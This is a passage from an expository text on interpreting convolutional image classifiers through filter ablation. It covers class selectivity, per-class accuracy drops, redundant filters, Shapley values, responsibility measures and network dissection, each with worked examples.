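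Their measures of damage also put selective filters at a disadvantage. After a ReLU, a filter with a selectivity of 1 outputs zero on every test picture outside its class, so zeroing it changes nothing there. Removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most the class's share of the pictures, which is 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. A filter that is active on every class has no such limit. The test loss has no fixed limit either, but it is also averaged over all the classes, and on ImageNet removing the selective filter cannot affect 999 of the 1,000.

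### Damage to individual classes

A measure without this problem already existed. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017) ranked filters for pruning by how much accuracy falls when each one is removed. It also defined a single-class version, which is the same as the class accuracy drop. For three important filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it compared the classes with the largest drops to the image patches that activated the filter most. One filter's patches contained smooth elliptical curves, and removing it reduced accuracy most for classes such as arch bridges and soup bowls. Another responded to the heads of insects and birds, and a third mattered most for long single objects such as oboes and banjos. Three chosen examples without a control cannot show how common such matches are. In the overall ranking, 17 of the first 20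 filters removed from AlexNet's first layer responded to colour, as did 14 of the first 20 in the second layer, which suggests that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), a reply to Morcos and colleagues, measured the class accuracy drop across whole layers. It used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. The experiments removed one filter at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for every class. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, one filter responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing another filter, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on "waterfall"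 by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

Removing a single filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the filters in that layer, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. A few classes improved slightly, with no apparent connection to what the removed filter responded to.

Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result that, across AlexNet's filters, removing more selective filters tended to reduce overall accuracy less. But it tended to cause a larger maximum drop in accuracy for any one class. Both can hold because a filter that serves a few classes can be vital to them while barely affecting average accuracy. The sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights predicted both kinds of damage, which may be why engineers often use it successfully for pruning.

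Selectivity is less reliable for predicting which class will have the largest drop. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on three copies of AlexNet to pick that class from a filter's selectivity for each class. On two other copies, it was right for 38.08% of the filters, compared with the 0.3% expected from choosing among 365 classes at random. One possible reason is that a filter can be equally active on two classes, such as the bed filter on bedrooms and youth hostels, and the class for which the network has fewer other cues then has the larger drop.

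Zhou and colleagues removed a filter by setting its weights and bias to zero, which may still leave it with a nonzero output if batch normalisation follows. This doesn't affect the bed and waterfall results, because they come from the original AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation. ResNet-18 does use it, and so did a modified AlexNet that they trained for comparison. The largest drops in class accuracy were smaller in the modified AlexNet than in the original. Training with batch normalisation may have caused this, since Morcos and colleagues found that it makes filters less selective, but incomplete removal could have contributed.

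Their other comparison does not have this weakness. They trained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, randomly switching off half the filters at each step. The trained network depended much less on single filters in that layer and more on those in the layer before it. How much a single filter matters therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

### Does choosing the worst class exaggerate the damage?

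The largest of 365 measured drops will be above zero even if a filter has no special importance for any class. Removing it will still tip some borderline pictures from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and by chance one class will come off worst. Suppose that 4% of each class's pictures tip in each direction, so that no class really loses anything. With 200 test pictures per scene class, the standard deviation of the measured change is

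$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.04}{200}} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. The largest of 365 such changes would typically be a drop of about 6 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Zhou and colleagues had only 50 test pictures for each. The standard deviation there would be 4 points and the typical largest drop about 13.

A largest drop of 10 points would therefore mean little on ImageNet. But the finding that more than half of the filters exceeded 10 points comes from the scene classifier. There, chance would produce a largest drop of that size only if about 12% of the pictures changed from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right, which seems a lot for the removal of one filter. The 23-point drop for "youth hostel" is a net loss of 46 of its 200 pictures, and "waterfall" loses 100. Chance cannot explain drops that large, though a fresh set of photographs would probably give somewhat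 lower figures. If the drops were due to chance, removing a filter that responds to beds would also be unlikely to affect youth hostels and bedrooms in particular.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control relevant to this problem. They treated the activations of a layer's filters at one position as the coordinates of a point. They rotated the axes at random, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the filters, then set one new coordinate to zero and rotated back. Without the zeroing, the predictions would not change. They compared the largest class drops from removing random mixtures with those from removing real filters, in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet-18. Removing real filters caused larger drops in both networks. Choosing the worst class inflates the drops for both mixtures and filters, so the difference must have another cause.

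The control is imperfect because removing a random mixture also did slightly less damage to overall accuracy. It therefore probably changed the predictions for fewer pictures, and chance adds more to the largest class drop when more predictions change. A stricter test would identify the worst-hit class on half of the pictures and measure its drop on the other half.

### Four filters, twenty filters and the rest

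Bau and colleagues used such a split with their VGG-16 scene classifier, but they ranked filters for a given class instead of classes for a given filter. For "ski resort", they ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training photographs. They then removed groups of filters and measured the effect on photographs not used for the ranking.

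| Filters left in the last convolutional layer | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other scenes combined, so it shows a smaller drop than accuracy on ski resorts alone. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Without the four filters it would recognise about 28%, and without the twenty about 7%.

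The 20 filters in the last row of the table are almost enough to tell ski resorts from other scenes, but with only those filters the network can no longer tell the other scenes apart. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class. Removing a class's 20 most important filters lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

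Classes share these filters. With 20 filters for each of 365 classes and 512 filters in the layer, a filter is on average among the top 20 for about 14 classes. A snow filter, for example, could help the classifier recognize ski slopes, glaciers and igloos. Bau and colleagues also scored how well each filter matched a labelled concept by measuring the overlap between the areas where the filter was active and the areas that contained the concept. Filters among the four most important for many classes matched concepts best, while those important to one class or none matched less well.

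So the filters that are easiest to name are probably not the most class-selective ones. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a filter's class selectivity predicted its largest class drop better than its match with a concept did. Morcos and colleagues' measure may therefore miss many of the filters most useful for a readable explanation, such as the eye filter in the example.

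Zhou and colleagues removed filters from AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. The first five removals lowered that accuracy by 28 points on average and the first ten by more than 40, while removing random filters had a negligible effect. A single filter can clearly matter to a class, but most classes depend on several.

### Training networks to be less selective

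Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective filters in the first place, because training shaped all the other filters to work alongside the one that the researcher removes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raised this objection, and added that ablation can also miss an important property if several filters share it. They changed selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

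$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's selectivity, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective filters and a positive one rewards them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the penalty lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was as accurate as one trained without the penalty, and only stronger penalties reduced accuracy. A network similar to VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only half a percentage point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of the normal level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and strong rewards cut the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%.

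A network could avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of filters, so that no single filter appeared selective. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the training had mostly reduced selectivity and not just hidden it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so class-selective combinations apparently remained there.

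These experiments show that a network can classify well with filters that are much less selective than those it would normally learn, which counts against the idea that class-selective filters are necessary for good image classification. They do not show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective filters, because the penalised network has learned another way to do the task, much as retraining after an ablation can replace a lost filter. Explaining the predictions of an ordinary AlexNet still requires knowing what happens when its bed filter is missing.

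*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) suggests why networks learn class-selective filters that they can do without. The researchers measured selectivity in ResNet-50s during training on ImageNet. It rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass through the training data. Over the next few passes it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Suppressing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start made the finished network clearly worse, but starting after five passes left it almost as good as normal. Many selective filters in these layers may therefore be left over from a stage of training when the network needed them.

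### Results that still conflict

Ranadive and colleagues also removed filters from fully trained networks, either the most selective ones first or in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing selective filters did less damage than removing random ones, which fits the results of Morcos and colleagues. In the last group of layers, removing selective filters did more damage. This is harder to reconcile with the earlier work, which had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in late layers. Both groups tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured performance over all classes.

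The number of filters removed may explain the difference. Morcos and colleagues removed one filter at a time for this comparison, while Ranadive and colleagues removed progressively larger groups. Removing one selective filter barely changes an average over 1,000 classes, but removing a hundred could worsen predictions for a hundred different classes, or eliminate all the filters that support one class. Measuring the drop for each class would show whether this explanation is right, but neither study did so.

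Activation strength could be another reason for the weak relationship. The selectivity formula uses a ratio, so it ignores how active a filter is. A filter with an average activation of 0.024 on ski resorts and 0.003 elsewhere has the same selectivity, 0.78, as one with 2.4 and 0.3. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) considered both properties in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. The study defined selectivity as the difference between a unit's average activation on one class and on other classes. The researchers sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by selectivity and overall activity, zeroed one group at a time, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

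In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. Removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking for pictures of bookcases. For pictures of juncos, a kind of small bird, removing a group from any layer lowered the correct class by no more than 60 places. Selectivity alone predicted the damage poorly because many selective units were only weakly active. This could explain why studies that ranked single filters by selectivity alone found little effect.

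The same experiment also showed that a group's activations can carry information about a class that the network does not use to recognise it. Hayne and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recognise a class from the activations of each group. Groups that responded less to the class than to others worked very well, since low activity is also a clue, but removing these groups did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class.

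The role of activation strength is not certain. Zeroing a strongly active unit changes the next layer more than zeroing a weakly active one, so part of the damage may come from the size of the change. A control with changes of equal size, like the one Kousar and Zia used for blocks, would separate the effect of activation strength from the effect of size. The pattern was also less clear in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, where zeroing other groups did considerable damage too. Each group contained a sixteenth of a layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about individual filters.

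The remaining disagreement is partly about emphasis. Leavitt and Morcos urge researchers to study patterns across many filters, while Zhou and colleagues consider it necessary to understand individual ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the dispute with the history of neuroscience, where researchers also began with single cells that responded to faces and later turned to whole populations of cells. They propose treating the single filter as a hypothesis about where to find the explanation, and testing it against smaller and larger parts of the network.

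### Evidence from newer networks

No one appears to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' class-by-class test exactly on a recent convolutional classifier such as ConvNeXt. The closest results for individual classes or categories come from other kinds of networks, and from groups of units instead of single filters. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied a network trained on images without class labels. Some of its units still responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words, and zeroing each set caused distinct, predictable recognition failures. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a similar test on the image-processing part of a multimodal model. Suppressing the top 10% of its face-selective units reduced face identification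 almost to zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a partly similar result for sound models. Zeroing the neurons specific to a class affected classification more than zeroing random neurons did, though the class-specific neurons were not always helpful. Removing them lowered accuracy for angry and happy speech but, in a test on musical genres, raised it for country and pop, possibly because the network had relied on them too much.

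The nearest recent counterpart to the work of Morcos and colleagues also measures overall damage. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) zeroed 2,720 filters, one at a time, in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They measured how closely each filter's activation was related to how far the network scored the correct class above its nearest rival. This relationship alone did not determine how much the loss rose when the filter was zeroed. The increase also depended, modestly but consistently, on whether other filters in the same layer carried a similar signal. In pruning tests on the same three designs, the best scores based on a filter's input and its overlap with neighbouring filters preserved 6.6 to 10.1 points more accuracy than the best scores based on its relation to the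 task, averaged over different amounts of pruning. A smaller trial on ConvNeXt pointed in the same direction.

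## What if several filters do the same work?

If a classifier has two filters that respond to snow, removing one may change nothing, because the later layers still get the same signal from the other. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters to "ski resort", although removing both might ruin the prediction. Conversely, each filter in a group can look indispensable even though the network could do without the whole group. Avoiding these mistakes requires removing filters in combinations, but a large network has far too many combinations to test.

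### Two networks with two filters

The problem appears even in a network with only two filters, A and B. Suppose both filters have an activation of 1 on some photograph. The network combines their activations, *a* and *b*, into a single score. An "OR network" computes min(*a* + *b*, 1), so either filter is enough for a score of 1. An "AND network" computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), so a score of 1 requires both. Both networks score 0 when both activations are zero.

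Zeroing one filter leaves the OR network's output unchanged but lowers the AND network's output by 1. The two single-filter effects therefore add up to 0 in the OR network and 2 in the AND network, although zeroing both filters lowers the output by exactly 1 in each network.

The Shapley value avoids this miscount. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Suppose we switch all the filters off, switch them back on one at a time in a random order, and credit each filter with the change in score when it comes on. A filter's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the OR network, the first filter to come on gets 1 and the second gets 0, while in the AND network the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each filter comes first in half of the orders, so its value is ½ in both networks.

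A third measure, responsibility, comes from the theory of causation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the responsibility of a cause as

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. In the OR network, filter A becomes decisive only after the removal of B, so *k* is 1 and the responsibility is ½. In the AND network, *k* is 0 and the responsibility is 1.

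| Measure | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one filter | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each filter | ½ | ½ |
| Responsibility of each filter | ½ | 1 |

Removing one filter at a time does not reveal that the filters in the OR network have any effect. The Shapley value gives them credit, but a filter with a value of ½ could be one whose removal leaves the output unchanged or one whose removal eliminates it. Responsibility distinguishes these two cases but ignores the size of the effect, a limitation that Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) criticize in *SUNY*. It also requires a cutoff below which a prediction counts as lost. With a cutoff at a probability of 0.5, a filter has a responsibility of 1 if its removal lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.49, but at most ½ if its removal lowers the probability to 0.51. Debbi (2021), in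 *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, nevertheless used responsibility to weight convolutional filters, both for pruning and for locating the important parts of a picture.

Running the experiment in both directions distinguishes the two networks. Removing one filter from the intact network reveals both filters in the AND network but neither in the OR network. Restoring one filter when both are off reveals both filters in the OR network but neither in the AND network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to interventions on language models, uses the same AND and OR examples.

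### Necessary and sufficient sets

Removing a set of filters tests whether the set is necessary for a prediction, and keeping only that set tests whether it is sufficient. Xuan and colleagues turn both into numbers. Let *p* be the normal probability of the class, $p_{-S}$ the probability after the removal of a set *S*, and $p_S$ the probability with only *S* left. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{p - p_{-S}}{p} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{p_S}{p}$$

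If we treat the scores of the two small networks as probabilities, a single filter has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 in the OR network, and the reverse in the AND network. In either network, the pair of filters has a necessity and a sufficiency of 1.

High sufficiency can be misleading when there are few classes. In the earlier example with filters for snow, trees and water, keeping only the snow filter raises the probability of "ski resort" from 0.870 to 0.982, a sufficiency of 1.13. But turning off all three filters makes both logits 0 and the probability 0.5, which still gives a sufficiency of 0.57. The 20 filters that Bau and colleagues kept for "ski resort" passed a fairer test, in which the researchers measured accuracy against a known chance level.

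The complete network is always sufficient, so a useful explanation needs a small sufficient set. One way to find one is to keep removing filters until every remaining filter is necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the resulting set can still be larger than necessary. In their toy example, removing any one of three components gives wrong answers, but two of them cancel out, so removing both does no harm. Likewise, if one filter adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing either changes the logit by 5, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A stricter standard requires that removing any group of filters makes the set insufficient. The strictest standard requires that the network contain no smaller sufficient set.

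A set can also be sufficient for the tested pictures but fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues used software that proves properties of a network for a whole range of inputs. On small vision models, the sets they found this way kept the network's behaviour throughout the range, while sets chosen by testing samples could fail after tiny changes to the input.

### How redundant are real classifiers?

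In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) looked for overlap between units in AlexNet, Inception-v3 and two ResNets. They called units prunable if removing them barely changes the network's answers, and redundant if a weighted sum of other units in the layer can reproduce their activations. They trained networks with a quarter to four times the normal number of units per layer. In nearly all their experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Much of a wide network's extra capacity therefore seems to go into units it could do without.

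However, redundant units are not always prunable. Suppose two filters have identical feature maps with a pooled activation of 1, and their weights to a logit are 10.5 and −9.5. Together they add 1 to the logit, but removing either one alone shifts it by about 10. Casper and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that redundancy and prunability can occur separately. Similar feature maps are therefore a reason to test two filters together, but they do not show that one can replace the other.

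Full redundancy, as in the OR network, may be less common than partial overlap. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that testing components one at a time systematically misses causes when each is enough on its own to produce the effect. But he also notes that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each is detectable.

Whether filters look redundant depends on how a researcher measures the output. Suppose that "ski resort" leads by 4 logit points and that two snow filters contribute 3 points each. Removing one leaves a lead of 1 and the same answer, while removing both changes the answer. The pair looks like an OR network when measured by accuracy, but each filter has an effect of −3 when measured by logits. In the pooled, linear design, the logit effects of the last layer's filters add up exactly, so a filter's Shapley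 value for the logit equals the drop in the logit when that filter is removed. Some apparent redundancy therefore disappears when a researcher records logits as well as accuracy. The rest comes from ReLUs and the other operations between an earlier filter and the logits.

Backup components are harder to detect because they contribute only when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the backups found in language models make up for only part of the loss. In one case they made up for about 70%, so the original component still had a visible effect, though less than a third of its real size.

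Single removals can fail more seriously. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a tiny network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing unit 0 alone had little effect on the score, but it ranked as the most important unit by Shapley value, which they calculated by removing many different combinations of units. The network has feedback loops and was evolved in a way unlike how classifiers are trained, so this example shows only that an error this large can occur.

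### Shapley values for 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to complete image classifiers, under the name Neuron Shapley. Let *N* be the set of all *n* filters and *V*(*S*) the network's performance when only the filters in *S* are intact. The value of filter *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Each term is the gain from adding filter *i* to a set of other filters. The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of the same size, so each set size has equal influence on the average. This is the only way to divide the performance among the filters so that a filter that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable filters get the same value, and, if the performance measure is the sum of two others, each filter's value is the sum of its values under those two.

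Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that they studied, has 17,216 filters, and the number of possible sets has more than 5,000 digits. They therefore estimated the values with three shortcuts:

1. **Permutation sampling.** They shuffle the filters, remove them one after another in that order, and record the change in performance at each step. A filter's estimated value is its average over many shuffles.
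2. **Truncation.** Removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random reduces its accuracy to almost nothing. From that point on, the program stops running the network and records zero for all the filters that remain in the order.
3. **Bandit search.** The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must choose which slot machines to keep playing. To find the 100 most valuable filters, the program keeps a confidence interval for each filter and continues to sample only those whose interval contains the current 100th-highest value. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this required 8.7% of the samples that plain permutation sampling did, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

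Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change it. Random filters are an easy comparison, though, because the most valuable filters tend to lie in early layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. Ghorbani and Zou also made a harder comparison, ranking filters by conductance, a gradient-based measure of a unit's importance. They had to remove about twice as many of the filters ranked this way to do similar damage.

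The early collapse of the network also affects what the values mean. In the two-filter networks, OR and AND pairs have equal Shapley values. Suppose such pairs are part of a large network whose accuracy stays normal until a tenth of the filters are removed, then falls to zero. A filter in an AND pair gets credit if it is removed before its partner and within the first tenth of the order, which happens in 9.5% of shuffles. A filter in an OR pair gets credit only if it is removed after its partner and both are in the first tenth, which happens in 0.5%. The AND filters would then have 19 times the value of the OR filters. In a network as fragile as Inception-v3, a list of the filters with the highest values may therefore still omit many that can substitute for each other.

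### Filters for one class, and a repair

To find filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou measured how much filters contributed to accuracy on that class. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the 40 most valuable of the remaining filters sharply reduced accuracy on the class and left overall accuracy intact. Ranking filters by removing them one at a time, by the size of their weights or by the strength of their activations was generally less effective. The comparison with one-at-a-time removal suggests that interactions between filters affect which ones matter most.

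For carousels, removing 10 filters cut accuracy to 20%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. The corresponding figures for conductance were 64% and 40%. The test used only 25 photographs, so 20% means five correct answers and 8% means two. The lists also don't fully explain the classes, because the procedure excluded generally important filters. If a filter for snow helped with many classes, for example, the procedure might have excluded it before ranking the filters for any of them. Some listed filters also have no obvious connection to their class, such as one for dumbbells that responds to people with bare arms.

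Filters with negative values lower the performance measure, so removing them might repair a network. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on a SqueezeNet that classifies faces as male or female. It was 98.0% accurate on its usual test photographs but 54.7% accurate on Black women in a collection designed to represent Black and white women and men equally. They computed the filters' values on half of that collection, removed the filters with the most negative values, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9% and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, while accuracy on the original photographs fell slightly.

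If the four groups are equally large, these figures put average accuracy for the three groups other than Black women at 95.0% both before and after the repair. Ghorbani and Zou report a substantial improvement for white women, so on that assumption accuracy on men must have fallen. Removing the filters may have made the network more likely to answer "female" for any face. Separate error rates for all four groups would show whether it had become better at recognising women or was only answering "female" more often.

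The number of filters a network depends on also varies with its training. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, as Zhou and colleagues had done for one layer of AlexNet. This SqueezeNet withstood the removal of valuable filters better, though removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values for small networks with 200 hidden units that recognise handwritten digits. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 most valuable units reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, the network still recognised half of the digits correctly after losing its top 40 units.

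### Following effects from layer to layer

A list of Shapley values does not show how filters in different layers work together. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, investigate this by cutting the connections between filters instead of switching whole filters off. They call these cuts path interventions. If $w_j$ stands for the weights that connect filter *j* to selected filters in the next layer, the effect on a class's logit is

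$$\text{effect} = z_c(w_j \leftarrow \beta w_j) - z_c$$

A *β* of 0 cuts the connections completely, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens them.

The procedure works backwards from the output. For the handwritten digit 3, Ahmad and colleagues cut the connection from each unit in the last hidden layer to the output for "3", one unit at a time, and measured the effect on that output's logit across many pictures of the digit. They used a t-test with a 5% threshold to check whether the average effect differed from zero by more than chance would explain. They called a unit critical if disconnecting it significantly lowered the logit, and harmful if disconnecting it raised the logit. In the layer before, they took each unit in turn and cut all its connections to the critical units at once. Repeating this back to the first layer produces a graph of critical units and connections for each class.

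Cutting connections can reveal effects that ablating a whole filter hides, because a filter may support a class through one path and oppose it through another. In an extreme case from Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network, cutting only unit 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal, but removing the unit with all 11 of its connections did almost no damage.

Ahmad and colleagues also measure the effect of every cut at the output. This matters because effects do not always carry over from step to step. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival. Similarly, one filter can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the logit, while the first has almost no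 effect on the logit.

However, the procedure still tests the units in each layer one at a time, so it would miss two filters that can fully replace each other. The 5% threshold also produces false positives. In a layer of 512 filters with no average effect on the class, about 26 would pass by chance.

Ahmad and colleagues evaluated their graphs on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and a small ConvNeXt. They repeated the search 1,000 times with different values of *β* up to about 0.5, and between 98% and 100% of the units appeared every time. The last layer must give this result, because the logit there changes in proportion to 1 − *β* and a t-test gives the same answer when every effect shrinks by the same factor. Agreement in the earlier layers is more informative, but it shows only that the choice of *β* matters little, not that the graph is correct.

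The more direct test was to switch off the critical units for ten ImageNet classes. In all four networks, switching off fewer than 20% of a class's critical units sharply reduced accuracy on that class. Half of the critical units made up at most 3.8% of a network. Switching off the same number of random units from the same layers would show how much of the drop in accuracy was specific to the critical units.

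### Many runs and long explanations

Measuring every pair of filters in Inception-v3 would take about 148 million runs per photograph. Ghorbani and Zou's search for the most valuable filters took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, and the search must be repeated for each new performance measure. Casper and colleagues point out that finding the largest set of units a network can lose while keeping a given share of its answers is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. According to Hadad and colleagues, the number of tests in the thorough version of the one-by-one search for a small sufficient set can grow with the square of the number of components.

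Gradients require much less computation, but they can miss redundant filters, just as single removal does. In the OR network with both filters at 1, reducing either activation slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient estimates each filter's effect as zero. A researcher who used gradients to choose candidates for a more careful test would discard both filters.

These methods also produce long explanations. Ghorbani and Zou removed up to 40 filters for one class. If half of a class's critical units make up 3.8% of a network, the complete graph for that class would contain about 300 filters in a network of 4,000. Ahmad and colleagues intend their graphs for experts who repair networks and say the method is not designed to produce explanations for other users.

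Choosing the smallest sufficient set shortens an explanation but can leave out important information. In the OR network, filter A alone is a smallest sufficient set, and so is filter B. An explanation that mentions only A is correct that A is enough to produce the score, but a reader could wrongly infer that removing A would change the prediction. Listing both filters with their Shapley values would not solve this, because the list would look the same for the AND network. The explanation has to state that either filter is enough. With dozens of filters, there would be too many such statements to read, unless many of the filters respond to the same pattern and one word can describe them all.

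## How does an influential filter get a name?

Researchers usually name an influential filter in two steps. They first rank a layer's filters by how much ablating each one lowers accuracy on a class. They then collect the images that activate each high-ranking filter most, and describe what these images, or the areas in them that most activate the filter, have in common. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, the four filters that mattered most to "ski resort" got their names (snow, mountains, houses and trees) from the second step.

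A filter's name comes from the images that activate it most, so the name is not a causal finding. Ablation shows that the classifier needs a certain filter to recognise ski resorts, and the images show that snow activates this filter, but neither result shows that the classifier needs the filter's response to snow. Suppose the filter also responds, a little less strongly, to ski lifts. The images that activate it most would all show snow, and a researcher would name it "snow", even if most of the drop in accuracy for the class came from losing the response to lifts.

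### Network dissection

A widely used method for the second step is network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. The updated version that Bau and colleagues applied to their VGG-16 in 2020 works as follows:

1. Run the network on many photographs and find the activation that the filter exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all photographs together. (The 2017 version used 0.5%.)
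2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its photograph and mark the area above this threshold. Some photographs have a large active area and many have none.
3. Mark the area of every concept in every photograph. A segmentation model, which assigns concepts to individual pixels, does this for 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours. (The 2017 version used Broden, a collection of images that already had labels for 1,197 concepts.)
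4. Compare the filter's active area with the area of each concept, and label the filter with the concept that matches best.

The measure of a match is intersection over union, or IoU. If $M_k$ is the active area of filter *k* and $L_c$ the area of concept *c*, each added up over all the photographs, then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The numerator is the area that the two share, and the denominator is the area that at least one of them covers. Take 100 photographs, each with a 14×14 feature map, and skip the enlargement for simplicity. There are 19,600 positions, so the filter's active area is the top 196. Three invented concepts might compare with it like this:

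| Concept | Positions with the concept | Shared with the active area | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 400 | 120 | 476 | 25.2% |
| Ski | 20 | 15 | 201 | 7.5% |
| Mountain | 900 | 60 | 1,036 | 5.8% |

The filter's label is "snow", although 76 of its 196 active positions contain no snow. The method discards the other two matches.

Bau and colleagues counted a filter as matching a concept only if its best IoU was at least 4%. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16, which has 512 filters, they found matches for 93 different concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched more than one filter.

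One of the airplane filters, number 150, had an IoU of only 9.0%. None of the network's 365 scene classes is an airplane, so the researchers tested the filter on ImageNet, which was not used to train this network. They counted an image as an airplane if the filter's highest activation in it exceeded 23.4. This rule separated the classes "airliner" and "warplane" from all other ImageNet classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

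A filter can overlap poorly with airplanes and still classify fairly well because airplanes are rare. Five of the scene classes involve aviation. If airplanes filled a tenth of every photograph in these classes and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.14% of the total area. The filter's active area is always 1% of the total, so even a filter that covered every airplane completely could reach an IoU of no more than 14%. On these assumptions, an IoU of 9.0% means the filter's active area includes about two thirds of all airplane pixels, but about 91% of the active area is on something else.

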